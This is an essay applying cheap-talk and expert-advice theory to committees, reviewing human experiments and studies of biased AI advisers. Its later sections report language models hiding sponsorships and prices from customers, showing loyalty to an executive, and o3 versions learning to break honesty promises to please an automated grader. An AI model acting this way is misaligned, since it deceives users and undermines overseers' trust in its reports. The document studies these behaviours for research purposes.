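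In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) had listeners guess whether a number was positive or negative. One expert always wanted them to guess positive and the other always wanted them to guess negative, and each paid more for a bigger lie. Despite this penalty, listeners who heard both experts did no better on average than those who heard one. The two experts together spent about twice as much on misreporting as a single expert did, and each was less likely to persuade the listener than a single expert was.

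Albertazzi and colleagues also review a 2019 experiment by Minozzi and Woon in which the experts spoke in turn, and a second expert again didn't improve decisions. *Cheap talk games with two-senders and different modes of communication* (2021) found no significant overcommunication with two experts, whether they spoke at the same time or in turn. A committee therefore shouldn't count on opposed experts showing the extra candour that single experts show in the laboratory.

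Competition was more useful when experts could withhold evidence but couldn't lie. In a 2021 experiment by Sheth, also covered in that review, competition led experts to disclose more and improved outcomes for listeners, though they still withheld some information.

### Two experts and two issues

*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested a simple version of Battaglini's two-issue scheme on 492 students in Taiwan. The state was left or right on one issue and up or down on the other, so a random guess at both would be right 25 percent of the time. The first expert was the one to trust on left or right, and the second on up or down.

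| Version | One expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert's favourite action matches the listener's on one issue in every state | 45% | 73% |
| The match fails for each expert in one of the four states | 39% | 48% |
| As in the second row, but each expert may speak only about their own issue | not tested | 84% |

The percentages are how often listeners chose the best action in the last 30 of 50 rounds. Listeners did significantly better with two experts than with one in both comparisons. Restricting what the experts could say helped even more, because they could no longer contradict each other. The restriction worked equally well when the first expert had to answer an odd question, such as whether the state was one of "left and up" or "right and down".

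Lai and colleagues then removed "right and down" from the possible states, so if one expert reported "right" and the other "down", at least one had lied. To keep both experts honest, the listener would usually have to respond with "left and up", which contradicts both reports. Listeners didn't do this. Success fell from 84 to 50 percent on a measure that also takes account of what the experts said. This supports Krehbiel's doubts about equilibria that depend on strange responses to disagreement.

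Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, used a much larger set of states. In their experiment with 249 subjects in New York, a computer picked a point on each of two circles, which gave 129,600 possible combinations. In the easiest version, each expert was unbiased about one circle and wanted a point 60 degrees too far on the other. The listener only had to follow each expert on the circle where that expert was unbiased. On a scale where 0 means no information and 100 means a perfect decision, listeners scored 77 on average, and they found the exact combination in 58 of 240 decisions.

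The average score fell to 40 when both experts were biased by 45 degrees on both circles, in opposite directions on the first and in the same direction on the second. Suppose the right answers were 100 and 200 degrees, and one expert reported 55 and 245 while the other reported 145 and 245. The listener could find the first answer by taking the midpoint of 55 and 145. For the second, the listener could use the 90-degree gap between the reports on the first circle to work out that each expert was exaggerating by half that amount, then subtract 45 from 245 to get 200.

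Listeners did not make this connection. They treated the circles as separate problems and subtracted about 29 degrees from the reports on the second, regardless of the gap on the first. The experts' reports were also less consistent in this version, but Vespa and Wilson attribute at most half of the lost accuracy to that. The two experiments suggest that a committee should ask each expert only the question on which it can trust them, rather than expect its members to work out the answer from two full sets of recommendations.

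### What the Hong Kong experiment leaves out

The students stood to gain little money from getting the decision right. A decision-maker who ignored every report and always chose 50 would still have earned about 83 of the 100 points in an average round. At a bias of 10, the best and worst arrangements differed by less than one point. The neutral instructions may also matter, since Minozzi and Woon (2013) found that competing experts exaggerated more in early rounds when the instructions used political language.

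In the experiment, one student played the role of the whole floor, and nobody voted. In a five-person committee, a majority vote would limit the damage if only one member froze on hearing conflicting reports, but not if most members did. Vespa and Wilson mention an experiment by Charles Plott and Llewellyn that comes closer to a real committee, in which five members with different preferences vote after two biased experts give public advice on two issues.

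The computer also showed the experts in Hong Kong the true number, so the experiment could not test whether a closed rule encourages experts to gather information. The computer enforced the closed rule as well, so decision-makers could not break a promise not to amend.

The researchers did not test a closed rule with a single expert, the case in which the theory gives the floor the strongest reason to restrict amendments. The theory predicts a payoff of −153 in that case at a bias of 10. But single experts in the laboratory already achieved −134 under the open rule, so the closed rule would have had to do better than predicted to improve on it.

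## How AI systems communicate when given a biased goal

Researchers have run laboratory experiments with students as the expert, and have also put computer programs in that role. Some programs start with no language and learn which messages to send from the rewards that follow. Others are language models, which can already use English and get their bias from a written instruction.

### A sender that learns from rewards

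*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) is motivated by platforms like Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts who are free to ignore them. In the paper's model, the sender is a *reinforcement-learning* algorithm, which tries out messages and repeats the ones that brought high rewards, and the listener is fully rational.

The state is one of 21 figures from 0 to 1, spaced 0.05 apart. There are also 21 messages, which need not mean anything at the start. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and message, estimating the reward from sending that message in that state. The reward is the expert's squared-error loss with a minus sign. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

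new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × latest reward.

Suppose the right budget is 0.40, the sender's bias is 0.1, and the algorithm's estimated reward for some message is −0.0100. The algorithm sends that message and the listener sets a budget of 0.45. Because the sender's ideal budget is 0.50, the reward is −0.0025, and the estimate rises to −0.0096. This is a simple form of *Q-learning*, where Q stands for the estimates.

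The algorithm favours messages with high estimates but also experiments, often at first and less over time, until only about one message in a thousand is purely random. The listener knows how often the algorithm currently sends each message in each state, but can't tell which messages are experiments. She sets the budget at the average of the states that could have produced the message.

When the bias is zero, this process reliably creates a language. Even when the algorithm started out babbling, it eventually conveyed enough to achieve at least 98 percent of the possible gain from information. It never reached full honesty in the main simulations, because the algorithm sometimes experiments with random messages, which makes the listener cautious. If one message in ten were random, an otherwise honest message for 0.20 would lead to a budget of 0.23. When the true value is 0.20, the algorithm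 would do better by sending the message for 0.15, which would lead to a closer budget of 0.185.

### A language that never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that if the bias is more than half the gap between neighbouring figures (here, more than 0.025), the algorithm can't settle on any equilibrium as long as it keeps experimenting a little.

The two-interval equilibrium of the budget problem, in which the committee sets 0.15 or 0.65, breaks down if there is a spare message that belongs to neither interval. At first the algorithm sends this message only at random, so the committee responds to it with 0.5. A sender with a bias of 0.1 prefers 0.5 to both 0.15 and 0.65 whenever the right figure is between 0.225 and 0.475, so the algorithm learns to send the spare message in that range.

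Using every message doesn't help. If the algorithm happens to send one of the "low" messages slightly more often for the higher figures in the lower interval, the listener responds with a slightly higher budget. That makes the message more attractive for those figures, and the difference grows.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the algorithm ended up in a cycle. It used the same message for a group of high figures, as in an ordinary equilibrium. Below a cutoff, it used more precise messages whose meanings kept changing.

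With a bias of 0.1, for example, the sender's best budget is 0.20 when the right figure is 0.10, so the algorithm learns to send the message it has been using for 0.20. The listener now hears that message in both states and responds with about 0.15. This is too low for the sender when the right figure is 0.20, so in that state the algorithm switches to a message it has been using for a higher figure.

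Eventually the algorithm sends the message for the lowest figure only by accident. The listener then responds with a value close to 0.5, and the algorithm starts using that message for figures near the middle. Calvano and colleagues compare the pattern to an escalator.

The algorithm can reuse abandoned messages, unlike an expert who exaggerates more and more until he reaches the top of the scale. The listener always knows what each message currently means. In the simulations, both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. It probably helps that the algorithm changes its table in small steps, so it can't exploit the listener's interpretation before she revises it.

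Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform could gain by leaving its advice to such an algorithm, even if it could work out the best equilibrium itself, but it would have to decide how quickly to reduce the algorithm's experimentation. Reducing it very slowly nearly always led to full honesty when the sender had no bias, but eventually lowered the sender's payoff when there was a bias.

The result depends on the listener keeping up with changes in the algorithm's language. In an extension, she has to learn the language, but she still learns faster than the algorithm changes it. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a slower listener would get less information, and that the cycle might even collapse into babbling, where messages carry no information. An Airbnb host who sees a few price suggestions a week may well learn too slowly to keep up.

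The sender is also much simpler than a commercial system. Its table has 441 separate entries, so what it learns to say when the figure is 0.40 does not carry over to 0.45. The simulations with a bias ran for up to ten million rounds. In some variations, a fraction of listeners took messages literally, or the sender received a small penalty for departing from a message's ordinary meaning. In those variations, the algorithm learned similar patterns of communication and adopted the ordinary meanings.

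*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) reports an earlier simulation in which a sender and a listener learned at the same speed, with six possible figures, and experimentation eventually stopped. Most runs settled into an equilibrium. At intermediate biases, the sender conveyed as much as in the most or second most informative equilibrium. Learning from rewards therefore doesn't always beat the equilibrium limit. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the listener learns faster and experimentation continues, which may explain the difference.

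### Language models told to want a higher figure

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the expert's role in essentially the same budget problem. The prompt gave the right figure to six decimal places, the bias, and both sides' payoffs, and asked for one short message without an explanation. One version told the model to maximize its own payoff, and another told it that honesty was important. The biases ranged from 0 to 0.12. The models sent 39,569 messages, including those from later variations.

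The models mostly reported the right figure plus their bias. If the right figure was 0.40 and the bias was 0.08, a typical message was "0.48". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A listener who knows this pattern can subtract the bias and recover the right figure. The reports were almost the same whether the prompt emphasized payoffs or honesty.

To compare this with the theory, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the range into 20 equal bins and measured what fraction of the uncertainty about the right bin was removed by a message. A score of 0 means the messages convey nothing about the bin, and 1 means they always identify it.

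| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4 percent of its messages. As the theory predicts, the messages became less informative as the bias rose. But at a bias of 0.12, they still conveyed about four and a half times as much information as in the best equilibrium. Experimenters also see overcommunication in people, but it is less extreme.

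This doesn't prove that the models are honest. No listener ever replied to them. The researchers used the collected messages to calculate what someone who knew each model's habits would infer. Against such a listener, revealing the figure is also the selfish choice, because a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 by revealing it and 0.0496 in the two-interval equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that their results therefore don't show what the models would do if being vague served them better.

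The reports fit an attempt to mislead just as well. A trusting listener who heard "0.48" would set the budget at 0.48, the goal the prompt gave the model. The models sent single messages and never saw a response, so they couldn't learn to exaggerate more when listeners discounted their reports.

### Telling the models how many intervals to expect

The models might have revealed so much because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries are.

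The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could often supply the boundaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 percent. The other four models almost never named one. At a bias of 0.01, the hint lowered the reasoning models' information scores to between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the equilibrium score of 0.53.

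The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, as one would expect when the listener can decode a precise report anyway.

A model that names a correct interval may not have calculated it, because the formula for the boundaries is standard and was very likely in the training data. The models therefore also received a hint that overstated the number of intervals by two, giving a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2 percent. GPT-5.5 tended to use the false number and send labels such as "Interval 9", so it is unclear whether its success with the correct hint reflects calculation.

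Hasani Balyani and colleagues nearly reported the opposite result. Their original program used a single formula to convert the first number in each message into an estimate of the state. That worked when messages were plain numbers. After the hint, some messages read "Interval 7" and others "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", and the program treated 7 and 0.51 as values on the same scale.

At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80 percent of its messages, but the program classified it as using only two intervals. The program gave it an information score of 0.17, which rose to 0.54 after the correction. A second mistake had prevented the program from finding more than two intervals in any data. The researchers then added a check that compares the text of each message with the correct intervals, without estimating what a listener would infer.

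### Commercial bias in a prompt

In the budget problem, the listener knows the expert's bias, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice may not know that the company running it earns a commission.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The company's instructions suggested but did not require that the assistant favour certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of customers who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

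The models rarely lied about the flights, but they more often left out information. In a related test, where the customer had already asked for a cheaper airline, GPT-5.1 didn't disclose the sponsorship in 89 percent of the cases where it recommended a sponsored alternative, and some models hid prices that made the sponsored flight look bad. Such omissions are closer to withholding evidence than to cheap talk. In theory, a sceptical customer should assume the worst about a missing price, but a customer who doesn't know about the sponsorship has less reason to be sceptical.

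Asking for the evidence can greatly reduce biased recommendations. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on twelve models, ten of which were not in the original study. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent for ten open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero for two OpenAI models. The table probably helps because it makes the price difference hard to leave out, and these models seldom invent facts.

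A price comparison is less useful when the sponsored product is itself harmful. In another test, the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96 percent of trials. These figures come from a keyword search of the replies, though a manual check found few errors.

An assistant can also steer a customer through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Suppose a laptop seller's assistant is promoting a model with a long battery life. It could ask how much battery life matters and never ask about weight. The customer answers truthfully, and the recommendation fits the answers, but a lighter laptop might have suited the customer better. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this influence with simulated shoppers, so it shows how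 the steering could work but doesn't measure how often it harms real customers.

### How people respond to a sales assistant

Whether biased advice does harm depends on how much people discount it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, and others talked to one of five language models.

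| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

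People named the books they thought were being promoted. The last column is the average share of those books that were actually sponsored, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

The chatbot influenced choices through persuasion, since merely showing sponsored books first had little effect. The warning and labels told people about the bias, as mandatory disclosure would, but lowered the rate of sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive but made its intent harder to detect.

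The experiment shows that people discount a disclosed bias much less than the theory assumes, but not that they chose badly or how much worse their decisions become. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and there is no right answer to which novel someone should read. People also had little to lose. When offered a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. Learning about the sponsorship afterwards reduced the share who kept it by only about 5 percentage points.

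### Bias that nobody wrote down

In all these tests, the bias or sponsorship came from the prompt. A company can remove such an instruction, and an auditor with access to the prompt can read it. A bias that a model learned in training may be harder to find.

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on projects such as research. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was either just above or just below that target. The instructions told every model to be objective and differed only in whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

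When the forecast fell short, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percent of the project's budget, compared with 4.3 percent for those reporting to the auditor and 3.5 percent for those reporting to the board. Some response to a shortfall may be reasonable, so the evidence of loyalty is the difference between these figures. The increase was 3.8 percentage points larger for models reporting to the chief executive than for those reporting to the auditor (p = 0.065), and 4.2 points larger than for the other two groups combined (p = 0.027).

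The effect is modest, and three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus even when they reported to the chief executive. Two other results make loyalty a more plausible explanation. The bonus made no detectable difference when the spending couldn't affect operating income. In a follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive, the response was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2 points when it was another manager's.

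Training can also create a bias more directly. Developers use reinforcement learning on language models too, with an automated *grader* scoring their answers. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these two aims as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse.

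Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly wanted. It already broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time before reading any documents, so the large change came from telling it that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models on average increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership as training went on.

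The documents had to describe a grader and users with conflicting preferences. If the documents had said only that the grader liked double quotation marks, a model might have used them because it assumed that users liked them too. Stating the preferences in a prompt instead would have been unreliable, because models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test. One model sided with the users and explained that graders would reward this.

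These results show that training can produce a bias nobody intended, but they don't measure how large that bias is in the advisers people use. The o3 versions had no safety training, the tasks were about coding, and the invented documents may have had side effects. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

A bias towards a grader also fits the budget problem poorly, because it has no fixed size or direction. It depends on what the model has learned about the grader and on where the grader's standards differ from the user's. A listener therefore can't simply subtract it, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues' listener could when the prompt fixed the bias at 0.08. A good record on questions where the grader and the user agree can't rule out the bias either, just as an enemy in Sobel's model may tell the truth until a lie is worth more than being trusted.

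## What the theory predicts for committees advised by AI

Suppose a city council asks an AI adviser how much to spend on road repairs, and the adviser favours a budget 0.1 above the right one. The cheap-talk results apply directly under five assumptions, all of them doubtful for AI: the council knows the bias, the adviser can lie without penalty, the adviser already knows the right figure, nobody can commit to a rule in advance, and the council correctly discounts the advice.

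### A bias the council may not know

In theory, a small known bias makes the adviser's reports to the council less detailed, but a higher report still means a higher figure. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser can credibly distinguish seven ranges. With a bias of 0.08, Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate that the adviser can distinguish only three: below 0.013, from 0.013 to 0.347, and above 0.347. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the reports convey no information.

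In tests, language models did nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. They gave detailed reports but shifted the number, usually reporting the right figure plus the bias. A committee that believed these reports would in effect let the model decide, so naive trust does little harm when the bias is small.

Even a rough idea of the bias helps. If the council thinks the bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 and subtracts 0.1 from each report, its loss is about 0.0033. But this assumes that the adviser only adds its bias. An adviser that learned from the council's decisions would have a reason to exaggerate further. It is uncertain how much information its reports would then convey, although Calvano and colleagues' learning algorithm conveyed more than the cheap-talk limit to a listener who kept up with it.

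The council may not even know the direction of the bias. If the bias is small and equally likely to go either way, the council can take most reports at face value. A sponsored adviser usually leans in an obvious direction, so the council should discount its advice. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study delegation to an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, when the person delegating doesn't know which. They leave partial alignment, the case in the budget problem, to future work.

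### Choosing which facts to present

Developers can discourage AI advisers from lying. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued for or against it. When the instructions allowed lying, the models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing against the conspiracy than for it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them much less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so.

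In Kartik's model, even a modest penalty for lying removes most of the committee's loss. If training against false statements works like such a penalty, the committee should learn far more from an AI adviser than the cheap-talk limit allows. This is an inference, because the conspiracy experiment did not measure how the penalty grew with the size of the lie.

An adviser discouraged from lying can still choose which true statements to make. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that could offer facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade reduced belief in conspiracies by 11.6 points, about as much as an AI that was trying to persuade. The facts in that study moved people towards the truth, but an adviser with a stake in the decision could select facts that lead away from it.

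Suppose 40 percent of proposed projects are worthwhile. The council gains 1 by approving a worthwhile project and loses 1 by approving any other, so without advice it rejects them all. The adviser has five independent studies of each project, each with a 70 percent chance of being right. An adviser that favours approval presents one favourable study whenever it has one and leaves out the rest.

If the council thinks this is the only study, it puts the chance that the project is worthwhile at 61 percent and approves it. It ends up approving 90 percent of projects, more than half of them bad, and loses 0.10 on average, even though the adviser has told no lies. If the council saw all five studies, it would gain 0.24 on average, so it should ask what other studies the adviser has.

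Under majority rule, even complete and truthful information can leave every member worse off, as in the earlier three-member example. Giving each member a veto would prevent this, but training an AI adviser never to lie or leave anything out would not.

### Expertise that can grow

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, one purpose of a closed rule, which bars amendments, is to reward specialists for learning about a subject. This purpose matters less with an AI adviser, because a council can instead pay for it to spend more computing time on the question. But a closed rule still gives an adviser with a stake in the outcome less reason to hide what it knows, because the council can't amend its proposal.

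How much bias the council can tolerate also depends on the adviser's expertise. If the adviser can remove a share s of the council's initial average loss, full delegation beats ignoring the adviser when the bias b satisfies b² < s/12. The bias must be below 0.144 if s is one quarter, 0.204 if it is one half, and 0.289 if the adviser knows the figure exactly. A council can therefore gain from delegating to a more biased adviser if that adviser knows more.

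*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that delegating every kind of problem to an AI requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds can be rational with moderate misalignment if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the user or can do things the user can't.

Delegation with a ceiling does better than full delegation, but the ceiling has to hold. With a bias of 0.4, the council loses 0.0747 if the adviser respects the best ceiling, 0.16 if the adviser ignores it, and 0.0833 without any advice. The ceiling must therefore hold about 90 percent of the time for delegation to do better than no advice, even if its failures are unrelated to the right figure. An adviser that could choose when to evade the ceiling would do so whenever the ceiling mattered, which would amount to full delegation. With a bias of 0.1, the ceiling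 hardly matters, because the loss from full delegation is already small.

### Who can make a commitment

Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat language models as cheap-talk advisers because a model usually reports after receiving the facts and can't commit to a reporting policy that outsiders have verified. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, focus on the developer instead. A developer trains a model at great expense and then deploys it with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its responses. This commits the developer to a rule for every conversation, even though the model itself can't make commitments.

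Whether this commitment helps the council depends on what the developer wants. A developer that always wanted 0.1 more than the right budget would choose an honest adviser, just as the budget expert would commit to honesty if it could. A developer that wanted as many approvals as possible would do better with something like the prosecutor's investigation, which groups as many bad cases with the good ones as it can while still getting them all approved.

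The council also has to know the rule. It can learn about the rule from the model's past answers, but the rule may change if a developer updates the model or changes its instructions. Collina and colleagues expect cheap talk to become more relevant as AI agents carry more information from one session to the next.

### Copies of the same adviser

Averaging the advice of several copies of the same model reduces their random error but not the bias they share. Suppose each copy reports the right figure plus 0.1, with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. A council that follows one copy has an average loss of 0.02, and averaging ten copies reduces it only to 0.011.

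In theory, a committee can get honest reports from two experts with the same upward bias by having them report simultaneously and believing the lower figure, because neither expert gains by exaggerating alone. But copies of an AI model share the same weights, so whatever leads one to exaggerate is likely to affect the others too. Consulting several copies should therefore help little unless the main problem is random error.

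### Competition among differently biased advisers

Advisers from different developers may have different biases. Collina and colleagues show that competition between them can give a user nearly the same benefit as one perfectly aligned adviser. The user's goals must be close to a weighted mix of the advisers' goals. If u(a, y) is the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) is adviser i's payoff, there must be weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

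|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. The smaller ε is, the better the mix matches the user's goals.

For example, two drug companies might each sponsor an AI adviser for doctors. Each adviser values the patient's health but adds a bonus of 0.2 for prescribing its sponsor's drug, so neither is aligned with a doctor who cares only about health. But if the doctor chooses between these two drugs, the average of the advisers' payoffs is the health benefit plus 0.1 whichever drug she prescribes. Subtracting the constant 0.1 leaves the doctor's own payoff, so ε is zero.

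Collina and colleagues prove three main results about what happens in equilibrium, when no developer would gain by changing its own adviser's rule.

- If one perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user her best action, her payoff from consulting all the misaligned ones is at most 2ε lower than it would be with the aligned one.
- A less strategic user also does nearly as well as she could with everyone's information. She reports her current estimates honestly and usually, though not always, chooses the action that looks best. This result requires that her information and the advisers' largely overlap, and it allows extra losses for short conversations and imprecise choices.
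- If the user evaluates all the advisers first and then uses only the best one, she again loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned adviser. This result needs no assumption about how information is distributed.

The first and third results hold because any developer could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would follow. If none wants to switch, each developer's current payoff is at least as high as it would be under that rule. The same is true of any weighted average of their payoffs. One such average is within ε of the user's own payoff, so the user is at most 2ε worse off than under that rule.

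The developers have to take account of each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer when two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer gets half of the guilty acquitted along with all the innocent. The judge then reaches the right verdict in two thirds of cases, the same share as if he or she had ignored both lawyers and convicted everyone.

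In simulations of the third result, with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees. In most cases, adding a second adviser produced a significant gain.

Collina and colleagues also tested how closely a mix can match a user's goals. They had a language model rate movies using 100 differently worded prompts. The best mix with weights adding up to 1 had 71 percent less error than the best single prompt, measured against average human ratings. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the reduction was about 52 percent. A mix of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion polls better than any single model did. The researchers used the right answers to find the weights, but a user wouldn't need to know the weights, because the theorems require only that suitable ones exist.

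### When all the advisers lean the same way

In the budget problem, a mix matches the council's goals exactly if the advisers' biases can average to zero. Biases of 0.3 and −0.1, for example, average to zero with weights of one quarter and three quarters. If every adviser wants too much, the best mix puts all the weight on the least biased one. If that adviser has a bias of b, ε is 2b and the theorem allows a loss of up to 4b. This bound is lower than the council's loss without advice only if b is below about 0.02. The council might do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

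Collina and colleagues suggest that developers might all aim at the user's goals and miss in random directions, so that the errors cancel. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 independent models to guarantee, with 95 percent probability, that ε is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Far fewer companies train leading models, and they use similar data and methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

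The movie test provides some evidence of shared errors. A simple average of the 100 versions did worse than the best single version, which would be very unlikely if their errors were independent and centred on the human ratings. But these were versions of one model, so the result doesn't show how similar different companies' models are. The ethics test can't settle the question either, because the same model played both the human and the advisers. Any bias it had under every prompt would have appeared on both sides of the comparison.

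The condition is more plausible for commercial bias, since rival airlines or drug companies want different recommendations. It is less plausible for a bias that comes from similar training, such as a tendency to please automated graders. It could also fail for an oversight panel that asks AI advisers how strictly to regulate AI. If all the developers prefer lighter rules and their advisers share that preference, no weighted mix will remove the bias.

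### How well people discount AI advice

Collina and colleagues' three results all assume that the user draws correct conclusions from what she hears. Several experiments have tested how individuals, though not committees, respond to AI advice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then let them discuss five of them with a language model. For some people the model always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the helpful one 38 percent.

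A vote would make feedback more valuable. If each of five members independently had a 21 percent chance of accepting bad advice, a majority would accept it only 7 percent of the time. At 48 percent each, a majority would accept it 46 percent of the time, so voting would hardly help. Members who all hear the same adviser probably don't make independent mistakes, which would weaken the protection of a vote. Many committees also wait years to find out whether a decision was right, if they ever do.

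An AI adviser can also present many more claims than people can easily check. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first study, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

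The AI systems' advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, which reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were barely more likely to feel their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (correlation 0.05).

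This is strong evidence that people have trouble discounting false claims. It doesn't show that they were wrong to change their minds, since much of the information was accurate and the policy questions had no agreed right answer.

A hidden bias in everyday conversations seems to have much less effect than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

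Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) also argues, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. But a committee asks its adviser about the question it has to decide, so the 1-point effect may understate a biased adviser's influence on a committee.

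It's less clear whether an AI adviser shifts opinions only when it tries to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side significantly shifted people's positions, while models that only provided information had no detectable effect. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations with language models shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade.

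The timing and form of the advice may matter too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than written messages, and about two fifths of the effect of conversations with one model remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A committee that reads a written report and votes a month later may therefore be harder to sway than one that votes straight after a conversation, but it may also forget some of the good advice.

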